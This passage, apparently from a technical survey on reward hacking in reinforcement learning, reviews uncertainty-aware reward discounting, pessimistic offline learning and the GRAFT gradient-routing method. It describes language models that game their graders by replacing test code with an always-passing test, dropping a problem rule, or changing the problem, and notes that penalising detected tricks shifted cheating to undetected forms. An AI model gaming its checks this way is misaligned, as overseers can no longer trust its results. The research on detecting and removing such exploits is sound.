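A designer who has neither a trusted policy nor an estimate of the overall error might look for signs that particular rewards are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, published in April 2026, trains several Q-networks from different starting parameters and measures how much their estimates disagree. It also measures how much human judges disagree about the reward for a state and action. The agent gives a reward less weight as either kind of disagreement increases.

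In tests with simulated judges, the study reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than its baselines, and nearly no safety violations with 10–30% noise added to the judges' ratings. The study also proves that learning converges to a unique fixed point, but as with tabular Q-learning, convergence doesn't mean the resulting policy is the intended one.

The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. This is plausible for a learned reward in unfamiliar states, but it fails for a consistent scoring error. A boat that circles a lagoon thousands of times earns the same points on every lap, so its networks' estimates of the value of circling should come to agree. People who judge from the points would agree too. The method would then reduce the reward least where the agent exploits it most. Giving uncertain rewards less weight can also make some behaviour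 riskier, because it shrinks uncertain penalties as well as gains.

Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour can protect an agent even if the reward is wrong everywhere. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied offline learners, which train only on recorded data and can't try new behaviour. Many of these learners give low values to behaviour that the data don't cover, to avoid relying on guesses. On many standard datasets, these pessimistic learners learned good and safe policies even when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or reversed its sign.

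The explanation lies in both the learner and the data. A pessimistic learner has an incentive to stay in situations the data cover. Suppose a dataset consists mostly of long recordings of a robot walking, with very few falls. Staying within the data means continuing to walk. If every reward were −1, an ordinary agent that could explore would try to fall as soon as possible to end the episode, as in the termination exploits described earlier. A pessimistic offline agent might keep walking because it has little evidence about falling.

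This protection comes from the data, so it would disappear if the recordings contained many examples of the exploit. An agent that gathers its own data loses most of it, because the agent can explore an exploit until the data cover it. The protection also limits what the reward can achieve. If an agent behaves well regardless of its reward, correcting the reward may not improve the agent much.

### Confining what an exploit teaches

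A designer who has an exploit detector can penalise whatever it flags, which works if the detector catches every form of the exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens in language models when the detector misses some forms.

In their main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It also had to return the test code that checks its answer, and it received the full reward if the answer passed that code. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number is used once, or by changing the problem. The detector caught only the first trick. With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test most of the time. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, it stopped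 replacing the test but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of its answers, so a designer relying on the detector would have seen no exploitation.

The proposed alternative, GRAFT, keeps the reward unchanged and controls which parameters learn from it. It adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen model. Flagged answers update only the first set, and unflagged answers update both. The researchers also trained the second set by itself on a programming task with no exploits. After training, they removed the first set.

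Before the removal, the model used the first trick in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards, it used almost no tricks of any kind. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers let every answer update both sets, removing the same parameters left the model cheating in roughly 22% of its answers.

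GRAFT probably works here partly because the model can still earn the full reward with the detected trick during training, so it gains little by discovering others. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some of six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, undetected tricks remained common during training and removing the parameters still suppressed them. This suggests the removed parameters encoded something common to detected and undetected tricks. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for how this happens is limited.

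The method can fail if the detected and undetected tricks have too little in common. It can also fail if the model starts cheating in every answer, because it then never practises the intended behaviour. Some useful skills may be lost with the removed parameters, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. The researchers deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to undetected cheating, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice.

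In the six simpler tasks, discarding flagged answers also led to high rates of undetected cheating. MCVL could have a similar problem, although its screen doesn't rely on a fixed detector. Any exploit that gets past the screen enters the replay buffer and becomes training data for the reward model used to evaluate later transitions. The model may then assign the exploit higher rewards, allowing more transitions like it to pass the screen.

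GRAFT would need changes before it could work in a value-based agent. The language models learned from the reward for each complete answer, without bootstrapping. If a Q-learning agent stored the high value of an exploit in parameters that the designer planned to remove, the targets for earlier, unflagged steps would still include that value, and the remaining parameters would learn high values for the steps leading to the exploit. After the removal, the agent might still go to the place where it had used the exploit. To prevent this, the remaining parameters would have to learn from targets that leave out the exploit's value.
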